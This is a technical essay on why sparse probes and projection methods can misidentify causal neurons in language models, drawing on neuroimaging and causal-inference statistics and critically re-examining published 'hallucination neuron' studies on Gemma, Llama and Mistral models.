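A selected neuron may even be unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose neuron P responds to the model's uncertainty (variance 1) and the length of the prompt (variance 4), and neuron Q responds only to length. The behaviour follows uncertainty, which is independent of length. P alone explains 20% of the variance in the behaviour and Q alone explains none, but P minus Q explains all of it. A projection onto both neurons gives them coefficients of 1 and −1, so Q appears to matter as much as P if importance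 is judged by the size of the coefficient.

Researchers who decode brain recordings encountered this problem before anyone probed language models. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a case with two recording channels and two experimental conditions. The first channel correlates with the condition at 0.83 and the second at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. They point out that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

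Sparsity limits how many channels a probe uses but doesn't restrict it to channels that contain the signal, so a sparse probe can still include noise cancellers. Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal of interest appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Logistic regression put large weights on the upper right, where there was no signal, whether it used no penalty, an L2 penalty or an L1 penalty. Over 100 simulated data sets, the weights correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.65 with L1, 0.76 with L2 and 0.44 without a penalty.

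For linear models they offer a repair. Instead of the weights $w$, one looks at the covariance of each channel with the classifier's output $\hat s$:

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s),$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. They call $a$ the activation pattern. In the example with P and Q, the output P − Q equals the uncertainty, whose covariance with P is 1 and with Q is 0, so Q disappears. In the simulation, the patterns correlated with the true layout at 0.96 or better.

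Probe weights and activation patterns also differ widely in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained 150 probes on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether an internal state taken from step-by-step reasoning would give the right answer when copied into a run that answers directly. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The pattern almost coincided with the difference between the averages of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. Using these probes' weights to locate the information would therefore have been badly wrong. The probes used every dimension of a layer's output, with an L2 penalty, so the numbers don't carry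 over directly to sparse probes on neurons.

Switching to another explanation tool may not help. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular methods for scoring the importance of inputs consistently assign importance to noise cancellers, which statisticians call suppressor variables. For a linear model, some of these methods just return its weights.

Activation patterns don't show which neurons cause the behaviour either. In the six-neuron example, the covariance with Y is 1.2 for each A and 1 for B, so the pattern includes all six neurons. Q could still be a cause, because the network itself may subtract Q from P. Silencing Q would then change the behaviour. The probe's weight of −1 would be the same either way.

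### Causes that drop out

The opposite error is to leave out a real cause. This happens most simply when two neurons always have the same activation. Suppose the network adds half of each to the output. The projection keeps one neuron with a coefficient of 1, which combines 0.5 from each, and omits the other because it would add nothing to the prediction. Setting the kept neuron to zero then removes only half of what its coefficient suggests, and the list of selected neurons doesn't show where the other half comes from.

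Exact duplicates are rare, but near-duplicates appear to be common. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found that 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron.

A cause can also drop out because another selected neuron comes between it and the output. If an early neuron affects the answer only through a later one, it adds nothing to the prediction once the later one is in the model, but silencing it would still change the answer. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, use this chain to show that a brain feature can be irrelevant for decoding a response and still be one of its causes. Language models have dozens of layers, so such chains must be common in them. For this reason alone, a table that covers all layers will tend to favour late neurons.

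### Why even the best predictive set contains effects

Even the ideal set of variables for predicting a target Y contains non-causes, so their presence is not just a failure of small models. Pearl named this set the Markov blanket. Once its variables are known, no other variable helps predict Y, and the set contains nothing superfluous. If a causal diagram describes the variables and no two effects cancel exactly, the Markov blanket of Y consists of the direct causes of Y, the direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those effects.

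The subset includes the direct causes of Y because they determine Y as far as anything does. It includes the effects because they are evidence about Y, as smoke is evidence of fire. The third group, the other causes of those effects, helps in interpreting that evidence. Smoke is weaker evidence of fire if someone nearby is running a fog machine, so knowing about the machine improves the prediction, although the machine has nothing to do with the fire.

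Neuron E, which responds to the answer, belongs to the blanket of Y as an effect. A noise canceller can belong to it as another cause of one of Y's effects. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes this case, in which the target and the suppressor both affect one measured variable. The suppressor is independent of the target, but becomes informative about it once we know the value of that variable. B adds nothing once we know all five A neurons, which are the real causes, so it lies outside the blanket. It got into the projection only because the restricted model was too small to include all five.

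A researcher can keep effects of the written answer out of the blanket by recording every activation before the model writes anything. If the record is complete, the blanket would then contain only direct causes. But those sit at the end of the network, because the final state of the residual stream fixes the probabilities of the next token, and the earlier causes would drop out as in the chain above.

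Most probes use an incomplete record, such as the feedforward neurons of one layer, so causes outside the record act as hidden variables. In one diagram from Weichwald and colleagues, an unrecorded variable H affects both the response and a recorded feature X1. A second recorded feature, X2, also affects X1. Both recorded features help decode the response, but neither causes it. In a network, H could be an attention head, X1 a neuron that partly depends on it, and X2 an earlier neuron that also feeds X1.

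They conclude that, for recordings made before a response, decoding finds only some of the potential causes. They learn more by also checking whether each feature is associated with the response on its own. A feature that helps decoding but has no association of its own is not a cause, and Q would fail this check. A feature that has an association but doesn't improve decoding when all the others are included is at most an indirect cause. If a feature passes both checks, as X1 does, the data don't show whether it is a cause.

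These rules assume that no effects cancel exactly, which is doubtful in a network if some neurons remove what others have added. A neuron that raises the output through one path and lowers it equally through another would show no association with the output, even though blocking either path would reveal an effect.

### Predictors that can stand in for one another

Simulations in the statistical literature usually count a variable as relevant if it helps to predict the outcome, whatever the reason. In the simulations by Pavone and colleagues, the outcome is a hidden quantity f plus noise, and each relevant variable is a scaled copy of f plus its own noise. Changing any of these variables would not change the outcome, so they are all correlates in the sense used here. A method that selected only relevant variables would therefore score perfectly on this test, even though none of those variables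 is a cause.

McLatchie and colleagues use a simulation in which the relevant variables are causes of the outcome. It has 500 observations of 100 predictors in 20 blocks of five. Predictors correlate at 0.9 within a block and are uncorrelated across blocks. Only the 15 predictors in the first three blocks influence the outcome. Those in the second block have half the weight of those in the first, and those in the third have a quarter of it.

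By the decomposition, if a projection keeps one predictor from a relevant block where each has weight w, that predictor's coefficient will be its own w plus 0.9w from each of the other four, or 4.6w in total. It then explains 92% of what the whole block contributes, so a second predictor would add little. McLatchie and colleagues therefore expect the procedure to pick only one or two predictors from each relevant block. If it picks one from each, the list would contain three real causes and omit twelve, and each coefficient would be 4.6 times the effect of changing that predictor alone.

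To find out what could replace a selected predictor, they fit a separate model to each predictor and compare the models' predictions. The distance between two predictors is

$$\mathrm{dist}(j, k) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(\hat y_j, \hat y_k)|,$$

where $\hat y_j$ holds the predictions of the model that uses only predictor j. They draw the distances as a tree in which similar predictors join early. The tree recovers the blocks of five, and McLatchie and colleagues conclude that any selected predictor could probably give way to another from its block with similar predictive performance.

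That conclusion is about prediction. In a linear model with one predictor, the predictions are a rescaled copy of that predictor, so the distance between two predictors depends only on how strongly they correlate. The tree would show the same blocks if only one predictor in each influenced the outcome, and it does show 17 blocks in which none does. The tree can show that a selected neuron has close substitutes, but not which of them the network uses.

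For the six neurons, the formula gives a distance of 0.50 between any two A neurons and 0.30 between B and each A neuron. By this measure, B is the best substitute for any of the five causes.

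## Reading the projected coefficients and their intervals

A projection gives each kept neuron a coefficient with an interval that is often narrow. In the six-neuron example, neuron B has no effect on the output but gets a coefficient of 0.99 when it is the only neuron kept. Suppose we add random noise of variance 1 to the output, so that the coefficients are uncertain, and record 2,000 prompts. With flat priors, which favour no value over another, the reference model's 95% interval for B's coefficient typically runs from about −0.10 to 0.10. After projection onto B alone, the interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.03.

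The intervals don't contradict each other, because they are for different quantities. The reference model's interval is for the change in the output when B differs by 1 and the five A neurons stay the same. The projected interval is for the slope of the B-only model that best imitates the reference model's predictions, not for the effect of changing B.

We can also work out why the interval shrinks. With flat priors and a known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the coefficients of a linear reference model have posterior covariance $\sigma^2(Z^\mathsf{T}Z)^{-1}$, where $Z$ is the full table. Projecting every draw onto the kept columns $X$ gives

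$$\mathrm{Cov}(\beta_\perp) = \sigma^2 (X^\mathsf{T}X)^{-1}.$$

Under this formula, the variance of a kept neuron's coefficient is never larger than it is in the reference model. The reference model has to separate B from the five A neurons, which together predict all but 0.18 of B's variance of 1.01, while the restricted model has no other neurons to separate B from. The formula also uses the reference model's noise variance of 1, even though the restricted model's noise variance is 1.21.

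Wide intervals can also be misread, since one that includes zero may mean only that a neuron has good substitutes. Piironen and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which half the features were noisy copies of the quantity behind the outcome. These relevant features correlated at 0.8 with each other and about 0.63 with the outcome. With four features and a Gaussian prior, the intervals for both relevant ones excluded zero. With 50 features, the intervals for all the relevant ones substantially overlapped zero, because any of them could have a coefficient of zero as long as a few others did not.

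### Where the uncertainty goes

McLatchie and colleagues (*Statistical Science*, Special Issue on Contemporary Bayesian Prediction, 2025) show the narrowing in a simulation with 100 observations of 95 independent predictors, of which 15 are relevant. They gave the reference model independent Gaussian priors, knowing that it would overfit, and projected it onto the 15 relevant predictors. The posteriors of the coefficients narrowed and moved towards the true values, while the noise term grew.

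An overfitted reference model bases part of its predictions on the 80 irrelevant predictors. The restricted model can't reproduce that part, so it becomes noise, and uncertainty moves from the coefficients into the noise term. With flat priors, the formula above would make the intervals between four and five times narrower in this setting. McLatchie and colleagues consider this normal for a method that aims at prediction. They think the coefficients probably moved towards the truth because the projection used the known true model, which nobody has when the candidates are neurons.

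They also tested whether the intervals are calibrated, meaning that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. They used simulation-based calibration, which involves simulating many data sets with known coefficients, analysing each one, and recording where the true value falls in the posterior. If the posterior is calibrated, these positions are spread evenly.

Each simulated data set had 100 observations, 70 independent predictors and a yes-or-no treatment. The outcome depended on the treatment and ten of the predictors. McLatchie and colleagues ran a forward search of up to 30 predictors inside tenfold cross-validation and forced the treatment into every final model. The projected posterior of the treatment effect was overconfident when the reference model had independent Gaussian priors, but well calibrated when the reference model had an R2D2 prior, which is placed on the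 share of variance that the whole model explains.

They give three reasons why a projected posterior can be miscalibrated:

1. The projection matches predictions, which guarantees nothing about the coefficients.
2. It works draw by draw, which is an approximation.
3. The search and the rule for choosing a model size also affect the result.

The R2D2 analysis used the same search and the same draw-by-draw projection, so McLatchie and colleagues conclude that neither caused much miscalibration here. The miscalibration came from the Gaussian priors, which left a lot of uncertainty about the irrelevant coefficients, and the projection moved that uncertainty into the noise.

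The good result depends on the predictors being independent. A projected coefficient picks up the effects of dropped variables only to the extent that they correlate with the kept ones. The predictors in this simulation correlated only by chance, so the search could drop any of the 70 without systematically shifting the treatment's coefficient. If the treatment had instead had a correlation of 0.7 with a dropped predictor whose effect was 0.5, and both had variance 1, the treatment's coefficient would have been off by 0.35. A better prior on the reference model wouldn't fix that error. Neurons are much more like this second case, since most of the ones Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B had close substitutes.

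Correcting for the search doesn't help with this either. *Selective Inference in Growth Curve Models* (2026) makes two independent, randomly perturbed versions of the outcomes, selects variables with one and computes intervals from the other. The intervals then have the correct coverage, but for the chosen model's projection coefficient, which is still 0.99 when the model contains only B. Estimating the coefficients on fresh prompts also corrects for the search, but has the same limitation.

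### What a causal reading requires

For a causal reading, McLatchie and colleagues require every submodel to include the admissible set. This still applies when variables are selected to estimate a treatment effect more precisely, which they acknowledge may be tempting. An analyst who mainly wants the effect can skip selection and use a reference model that includes the admissible set.

Including the admissible set is not quite enough, because a model can contain all of it and still have other variables that spoil the estimate. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use causal diagrams to work out which variables help and which do harm. A set of controls is good if it blocks every non-causal path between treatment and outcome, leaves the causal paths alone and opens no new non-causal path. For a neuron X and an output Y, the main cases are:

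| Control variable | Example in a network | Result of controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of X and Y | An earlier neuron that affects Y both through X and by another route | Removes bias |
| Mediator between X and Y | A later neuron through which X acts | Removes some or all of the effect |
| Effect of both X and Y | A neuron on an answer token | Adds bias |
| Cause of Y only | A neuron unrelated to X that also affects the output | No change in bias, often more precision |
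| Cause of X only | An earlier neuron that acts only through X | No change in bias, often less precision |

The last row has an exception when X and Y also have an unrecorded common cause. In a linear model, controlling for a cause of X then makes the existing bias worse.

A search that scores models on prediction will often choose the harmful controls. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, a neuron E on the answer token equals X plus Y plus more noise, and both noise terms have variance 1. A regression of Y on X alone gives the correct effect of 1 and leaves an error variance of 1. Adding E halves the error variance, so the search keeps it. But the best prediction of Y is then E/2, so the coefficient on X is 0.

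In *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, Scholz and Bürkner (2022) simulated 28,800 data sets from a causal diagram with four kinds of control variable and fitted 1,728,000 models. Some of the models left out a common cause or included a shared effect. They concluded that choosing a model by its predictions is a safe way to find the best estimate of an effect only if the candidate models are sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure. A researcher therefore has to know a good deal about that structure before using predictive scores for this purpose.

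### Confounding caused by regularisation

Even a model with the right controls can give a badly wrong treatment effect if its priors shrink coefficients towards zero. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues call this regularization-induced confounding in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation* (2016). When the treatment correlates strongly with the controls, a model can fit the data almost as well with a larger coefficient on the treatment and smaller ones on the controls. The prior favours small control coefficients, so it pulls the treatment estimate towards the larger value.

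They give a formula for the bias under a standard normal prior on the control coefficients. With one control and a noise variance of 1, its size is

$$|\mathrm{bias}| = \frac{|c\,\beta|}{1 + R},$$

where $\beta$ is the control's effect, $c$ is the slope from regressing the control on the treatment, and $R$ is the sum of squares left over from that regression. The treatment's own effect doesn't appear. If both variables have variance 1 and there are 100 observations, the bias is about 1% of $\beta$ at a correlation of 0.7 and 33% at a correlation of 0.99. With 2,000 observations, the 33% falls to about 2%. More data reduce this bias, whereas they don't reduce the bias from dropping the control altogether.

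In one simulation, Hahn and colleagues used 1,000 observations and a treatment that had a true effect of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 with one of the controls. Ordinary least squares gave 95% intervals with an average width of 0.179, which contained the true effect 96% of the time. A shrinkage prior on the controls cut the average width to 0.077, but those intervals contained the true effect only 35% of the time. In the worst case they tried, with 100 observations and 30 controls, the intervals from the shrinkage prior were about an eighth as wide as those from least squares and contained the true effect 0.2% of the time.

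The problem also appears in real data. Hahn and colleagues re-analysed a well-known study of abortion and crime rates in US states, with 624 observations and 66 controls. For violent crime, the interval was −0.171 to −0.090 with least squares and 0.079 to 0.301 with the shrinkage prior. Both intervals exclude zero, but they have opposite signs.

This complicates the advice to use the reference model directly, because good reference models for wide tables rely on shrinkage priors such as R2D2. R2D2 did well in the calibration test of McLatchie and colleagues, but the treatment in that test was independent of the other predictors, so $c$ was close to zero.

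Hahn and colleagues' solution is to model the treatment as well as the outcome:

$$Z = X\beta_c + \epsilon, \qquad Y = \alpha(Z - X\beta_c) + X\beta_d + \nu.$$

Here $Z$ is the treatment, $X$ the controls and $\alpha$ the treatment effect. The first equation predicts the treatment from the controls, and the second estimates $\alpha$ from the part of the treatment that the controls don't predict, which is comparable to a randomised experiment. Separate shrinkage priors on $\beta_c$ and $\beta_d$ then do little harm, and in the simulation with 1,000 observations coverage rose back to 96%. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (2017) finds that the bias is a particular risk when confounding is strong and the treatment effect is modest. It recommends a related fix, adding an estimate of the propensity score (the predicted treatment given the controls) as another input.

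### Selecting controls twice

Economists have developed a similar solution for analysts who do want to select controls. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2012), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, propose double selection, which has three steps:

1. Select the controls that predict the treatment.
2. Select the controls that predict the outcome.
3. Regress the outcome on the treatment and every control selected in either step.

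The first step catches controls that selection on the outcome alone would miss. A control closely related to the treatment may add little to the prediction of the outcome once the treatment is in the model. Selection on the outcome then drops the control, and the treatment's coefficient absorbs its effect. In their *Supplementary Appendix* (2013), Belloni and colleagues show that selection on the outcome alone can fail even with a single candidate control.

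They also ran simulations with 100 observations, 200 controls and a true effect of 0.5. A 5% significance test should reject the true value 5% of the time. When the controls explained 80% of the treatment's variance, the test rejected the true value 98.7% of the time after selection on the outcome alone and 7.4% of the time after double selection. When the controls explained 20%, the rejection rates were 20.5% and 6.3%.

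If we force a neuron into a projection and let the search choose the rest, the search selects on the outcome alone, because its only criterion is how well the projection reproduces predictions of the outcome. Double selection would start by finding the other neurons that predict the neuron of interest. If that neuron is B, these are the five A neurons, and a regression that includes all five gives B its correct coefficient of 0.

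There are two obstacles to using double selection on a real layer. The first is that Belloni and colleagues assume a small number of controls is approximately sufficient. Their theory requires $s^2\log^2(\max(p, n))/n$ to go to zero, where $s$ is the number of controls needed, $p$ the number of candidates and $n$ the number of observations. With 50 needed controls among 10,240 neurons and 2,000 prompts, this quantity is over 100. The condition is a limit rather than a cutoff, but 100 is far from zero. The second obstacle is that double selection doesn't distinguish good controls from bad ones. A later neuron through which B acted would also predict B, so the first step would select it. Researchers can avoid this by considering only controls from the same layer or earlier ones.

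### The admissible set of a neuron

None of this statistical work is about neurons, so applying it to them again requires an argument. One big advantage of a network over a hospital is that we know the network's causal diagram. Each activation depends only on earlier ones, and every non-causal path between a neuron and the output goes back through that neuron's inputs. Controlling for everything upstream would therefore block all these paths.

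Unfortunately, controlling for the upstream values would also leave the neuron with no variation. Its activation is a fixed function of those values, so any two prompts that share them give the same activation, and there is nothing left to compare. Cinelli and colleagues warn that controlling for causes of the treatment can reduce precision because it reduces the treatment's variation. Inside a network, that variation can fall to zero. Hahn and colleagues' solution fails for the same reason, since it uses the part of the treatment that the controls don't predict.

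In the six-neuron example, A1 is the sum of the shared signal z and its own noise, e1. If we control for both, a coefficient of 0.2 on A1 fits exactly as well as a coefficient of 0, because 0.2 × A1 equals 0.2z + 0.2e1. If we control for z alone, A1 still varies through e1, so the regression correctly gives 0.2 for A1. The same regression with B in place of A1 gives 0. So z is an admissible set here, smaller than the full set of upstream values. In a real network, though, e1 would be something else that the network computes from the prompt, and it might affect the output by other routes. A researcher would have to know which upstream quantities have such routes.

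The other option is to control for the rest of the layer's state, meaning all the other neurons in the layer and the residual stream that bypasses them, at every token that later layers use. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. If the later computation is a linear function of this state, a regression on the whole state gives each neuron a coefficient equal to the effect of changing it. The regression only requires that no column of the table is a linear combination of the others, so it can work even if no two prompts differ in just one neuron.

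The six-neuron example meets both conditions, which is why the regression on all six neurons estimated every effect correctly. Near-collinearity would make its estimates too imprecise to be useful. If the A neurons left only 0.001 of B's variance unexplained, instead of 0.18, the standard error on B's coefficient would rise from 0.05 to 0.7 (with 2,000 prompts and output noise of variance 1). The interval would then include both 0 and 0.99.

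Nonlinearity is a worse problem because it can produce a precise wrong answer. Suppose that z and the noise terms are Gaussian, the output is the square of the mean of the A neurons, and B's activation is z². B still has no effect on the output. Yet a linear regression on all six neurons gives B a coefficient of 1 and every A neuron a coefficient of 0, which reverses their causal roles even though no neuron is missing from the model.

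A poor fit can be a sign that the coefficients may be misleading. The complete state of a layer determines the output probabilities, so if a regression on that state predicts them imperfectly on fresh prompts, either the later computation isn't linear or the coefficients are poorly estimated. In the squared example, the regression explains only 69% of the variance. But a perfect fit doesn't prove that the coefficients are right. If the A neurons had no noise of their own, each would equal z, the output would equal z², and B would predict the output perfectly while still having no effect on it.

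Language models are far from the favourable case. Many nonlinear layers usually follow the one under study, and the state is very large. For a 20-token prompt, one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 204,800 neuron activations, not counting the residual stream. With 2,000 prompts, least squares has no unique solution. To get an estimate, the researcher would need a shrinkage prior, which brings back the confounding that Hahn and colleagues describe. Setting the neuron's activation directly is easier, since it creates the variation that is lacking when the upstream values are held fixed.

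## Testing whether a selected set is unique and stable

Before setting any activations, a researcher can repeat the selection with different questions or a different penalty and check whether the same neurons are selected. This takes little compute because each repetition only requires refitting the probe. The hallucination neurons are a good example because several groups have repeated the selection and also altered the neurons.

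### How Gao and colleagues chose their neurons

Gao and colleagues averaged each neuron's contribution ratio (the size of what it adds, relative to the layer's whole feedforward output) over the tokens that state the answer, and separately over all the other tokens. They used 1,000 questions the model always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, which gives 4,000 rows at two per question. Only the 1,000 rows for the answer tokens of false answers are positive examples. The negative examples are the true answers and the filler text around both kinds of answer, and they keep the probe from selecting neurons that respond to any factual answer or to text in general.

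Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of the L1 penalty and kept the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the language model's performance on TriviaQA's trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Including the second score discourages selecting neurons that the model needs for other purposes. But because they used trivia performance under suppression to choose the neurons, it is no longer an independent test of them. Finally, they kept only neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions are associated with false answers.

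The table compares the probe's accuracy, in per cent, with that of a probe on the same number of random neurons. The last two columns are for questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist.

| Model | Selected neurons per thousand | Trivia, selected | Trivia, random | Invented, selected | Invented, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
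| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The selected neurons outperform random neurons by 14 to 20 percentage points on trivia, and by 7 to 17 points on biomedical questions and questions from web searches. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons do worse.

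These sets are very small, from about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to about 240 in Gemma 3 27B, and their size matters for the comparison. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) probed sets of many sizes in single layers of four models on medical questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. Selected neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.863 for the selected neurons, 0.859 for 500 random neurons, and 0.815 for all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

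The comparison in the table shows that the selected neurons are unusually informative for their number, but the rest of the network may also contain the same information.

### Selected for false answers, tested on compliance

Gao and colleagues' scaling experiment covered false information in the prompt and harmful requests, as well as false premises and mistaken objections. Compliance rates generally rose as the scaling factor went from 0 to 3, by about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. Gemma 3 4B, for example, first became more likely to give in to objections and then less likely.

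Gao and colleagues connect compliance with the trivia errors that the probe predicts by arguing that a false answer is a kind of over-compliance, because the model gives the requested answer when it should respond "I don't know". That is plausible, but the scaling results can't confirm it without a count of false trivia answers at each scaling factor. Gao and colleagues also don't report scaling random neurons, so we can't tell how much of the rise is specific to the selected ones.

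Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, measured how scaling neurons' activations changes the rate of false answers. They selected neurons separately in six domains, including trivia, law and computer code, and tested three models on 200 held-out questions per domain. Silencing the neurons raised the rate of false answers by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant, and both were the opposite of what was expected. They conclude that the neurons are reliable markers of false answers, but that sets this small don't control whether a model gives false answers. They add that compliance may respond differently.

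### Five checks on the selection

Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks as a minimum for any claim that a behaviour is located in a few neurons, and applied them to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They first confirmed that the probe works, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on web questions.

They say that the first two results exceed the original ones, but the comparison is unsound because their gain is AUROC minus 0.5, whereas the original gain is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons. They also attribute the original gains of 14.9, 15.0 and 11.0 points to a different model family, but Gao and colleagues report those gains for Gemma 3 4B. In that model, the original study selected about 35 neurons and the repetition selected nine.

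The table lists the checks, with results for Gemma. Where there are three numbers, the order is trivia, biomedical questions, web questions.

| Check | Problem it can detect | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | The selected neurons have substitutes | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 70%, 100%, 100% |
| Refitting on resampled questions | The list depends on the sample | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
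| Comparing L1 with L2 rankings | The list depends on the penalty | Less than 50% agreement | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervening on random neurons from the same layers | Any neurons there would have the same effect | No fixed threshold | Trivia accuracy 0.472 (selected), 0.482 (random) |
| Overlap between datasets and models | The list is specific to one dataset or model | Average overlap at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 for the three pairs of datasets |

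The percentages in the first row refer to the 19 of 22 neurons with close partners. The closest pair correlates at 0.973, but some partners are only rough substitutes, since a correlation of 0.7 means that either neuron accounts for about half the other's variance. The result shows that the selected neurons are replaceable. It doesn't show that they are more replaceable than others, because Cavus and colleagues don't report how many unselected neurons have such partners.

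Overlap in the second and fifth rows is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. The 0.47 for trivia therefore means six or seven neurons in ten typically reappear when the questions are resampled. The threshold is strict for very short lists, since two lists of four that share three neurons score only 0.6. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as working guidelines without a theoretical basis.

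Vaddi and Vaddi refitted each of their probes with five random seeds and found almost the same overlap, an average of 0.467. They took it as confirmation of a genuine signal, whereas Cavus and colleagues treat 0.47 as a warning. Random lists of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so an overlap of 0.47 is strong evidence that the probe has found a real association. But more than a third of the selected neurons change from run to run, which is strong evidence against naming these particular neurons as the location of the behaviour.

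### Why L1 selection is unstable among correlated neurons

Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. An L1 penalty is 2 whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron or 1 on each. When the neurons are only nearly identical, small chance differences in the sample determine which one gets the weight, and the result may switch in another sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4 for using one neuron and 2 for using both equally, so it spreads the weight.

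This also explains the low agreement in the third check. If ten near-copies share a weight of 2, each gets 0.2 under L2 and ranks below an unrelated neuron with a weight of 0.5. Under L1, one of the ten may get the whole 2 and rank first. So the two rankings can disagree almost completely even though both probes use the same information.

Faletto and Bien proved a version of this for the lasso in *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022). In their setting, a hidden variable and a weaker visible one both affect the outcome, and the data include two equally good, low-noise copies of the hidden variable. With enough data, the lasso almost always selects one of the copies, then the weaker variable before the other copy. Each copy has a probability of about one half of being the one selected first. With $q$ equally good copies, each one's share of the selections tends towards $1/q$. A researcher who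 keeps only the variables selected in most runs may therefore lose all the copies, even though one of them was selected in every run.

The choice of activity measure can also change which neurons are selected. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by the contribution ratio and by a simpler activation value that leaves out the size of the neuron's output. Probes on the two measures had nearly the same AUROC, usually within 0.003, but the two top-50 lists had only one to four neurons in common. Changing the prompt also affects the selection. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to reason step by step on trivia, the number of selected neurons rose from 71 to 171 in one model and fell from 131 to 55 in another.

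Even the size of the set is a poor measure of how concentrated the information is. Vankadaru and colleagues also trained an L1 probe on about 21,000 questions per model, and it kept 15% to 27% of the neurons in a single layer (1,619 to 3,806 neurons). A few hundred random neurons gave about the same accuracy.

### Overlap across datasets and models

In Gemma 3 4B, the lists for trivia and biomedical questions share four neurons, those for trivia and web questions share one, and those for biomedical and web questions share none. Cavus and colleagues call the first two overlaps significant, with probabilities of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ if neurons were selected at random from all 348,160. This is a very easy test to pass, because the expected overlap between random lists of ten and four is about 0.0001 neurons, so a single shared neuron is always significant. Neurons that predict false answers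 on one set of questions would probably do so on another even if none of them had any effect. A more demanding test would draw the random lists from neurons that predict about as well as the selected ones.

The trivia list from Gemma and the biomedical list from MedGemma share three neurons. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also among the four that Gemma's trivia and biomedical lists share. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments, without claiming that it encodes hallucination. The lists can be compared because MedGemma is a further-trained Gemma, so the same number refers to the same neuron in both, which is not true of Gemma and Llama. The three shared neurons therefore show that the selection partly survives further training, which is a weaker result than finding the same mechanism in two independently trained models.

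The probe trained on web questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, although the two lists share no neurons. Both lists apparently give access to the same information through different neurons.

But Vaddi and Vaddi found that average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. In one model, a probe trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so it usually ranked false answers below correct ones. Their domains differ more than trivia and biomedical questions do, and include classifying the mood of financial news. A wrong label there may have little to do with inventing a fact, so the drop doesn't by itself show that hallucination has a different mechanism in each field.

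### Reading the intervention results

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them and measured the share of correct answers on 500 held-out questions, using five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Selected neurons silenced | Unchanged | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
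| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that silencing the selected neurons has a significant effect that silencing random neurons from the same layers doesn't reproduce. They say this confirms the original causal claim, but the numbers support a much weaker conclusion.

Silencing the nine neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but it should have raised accuracy if those neurons drive false answers. In MedGemma, accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, so the results look more like mild damage from disturbing the network than like control over false answers in both directions.

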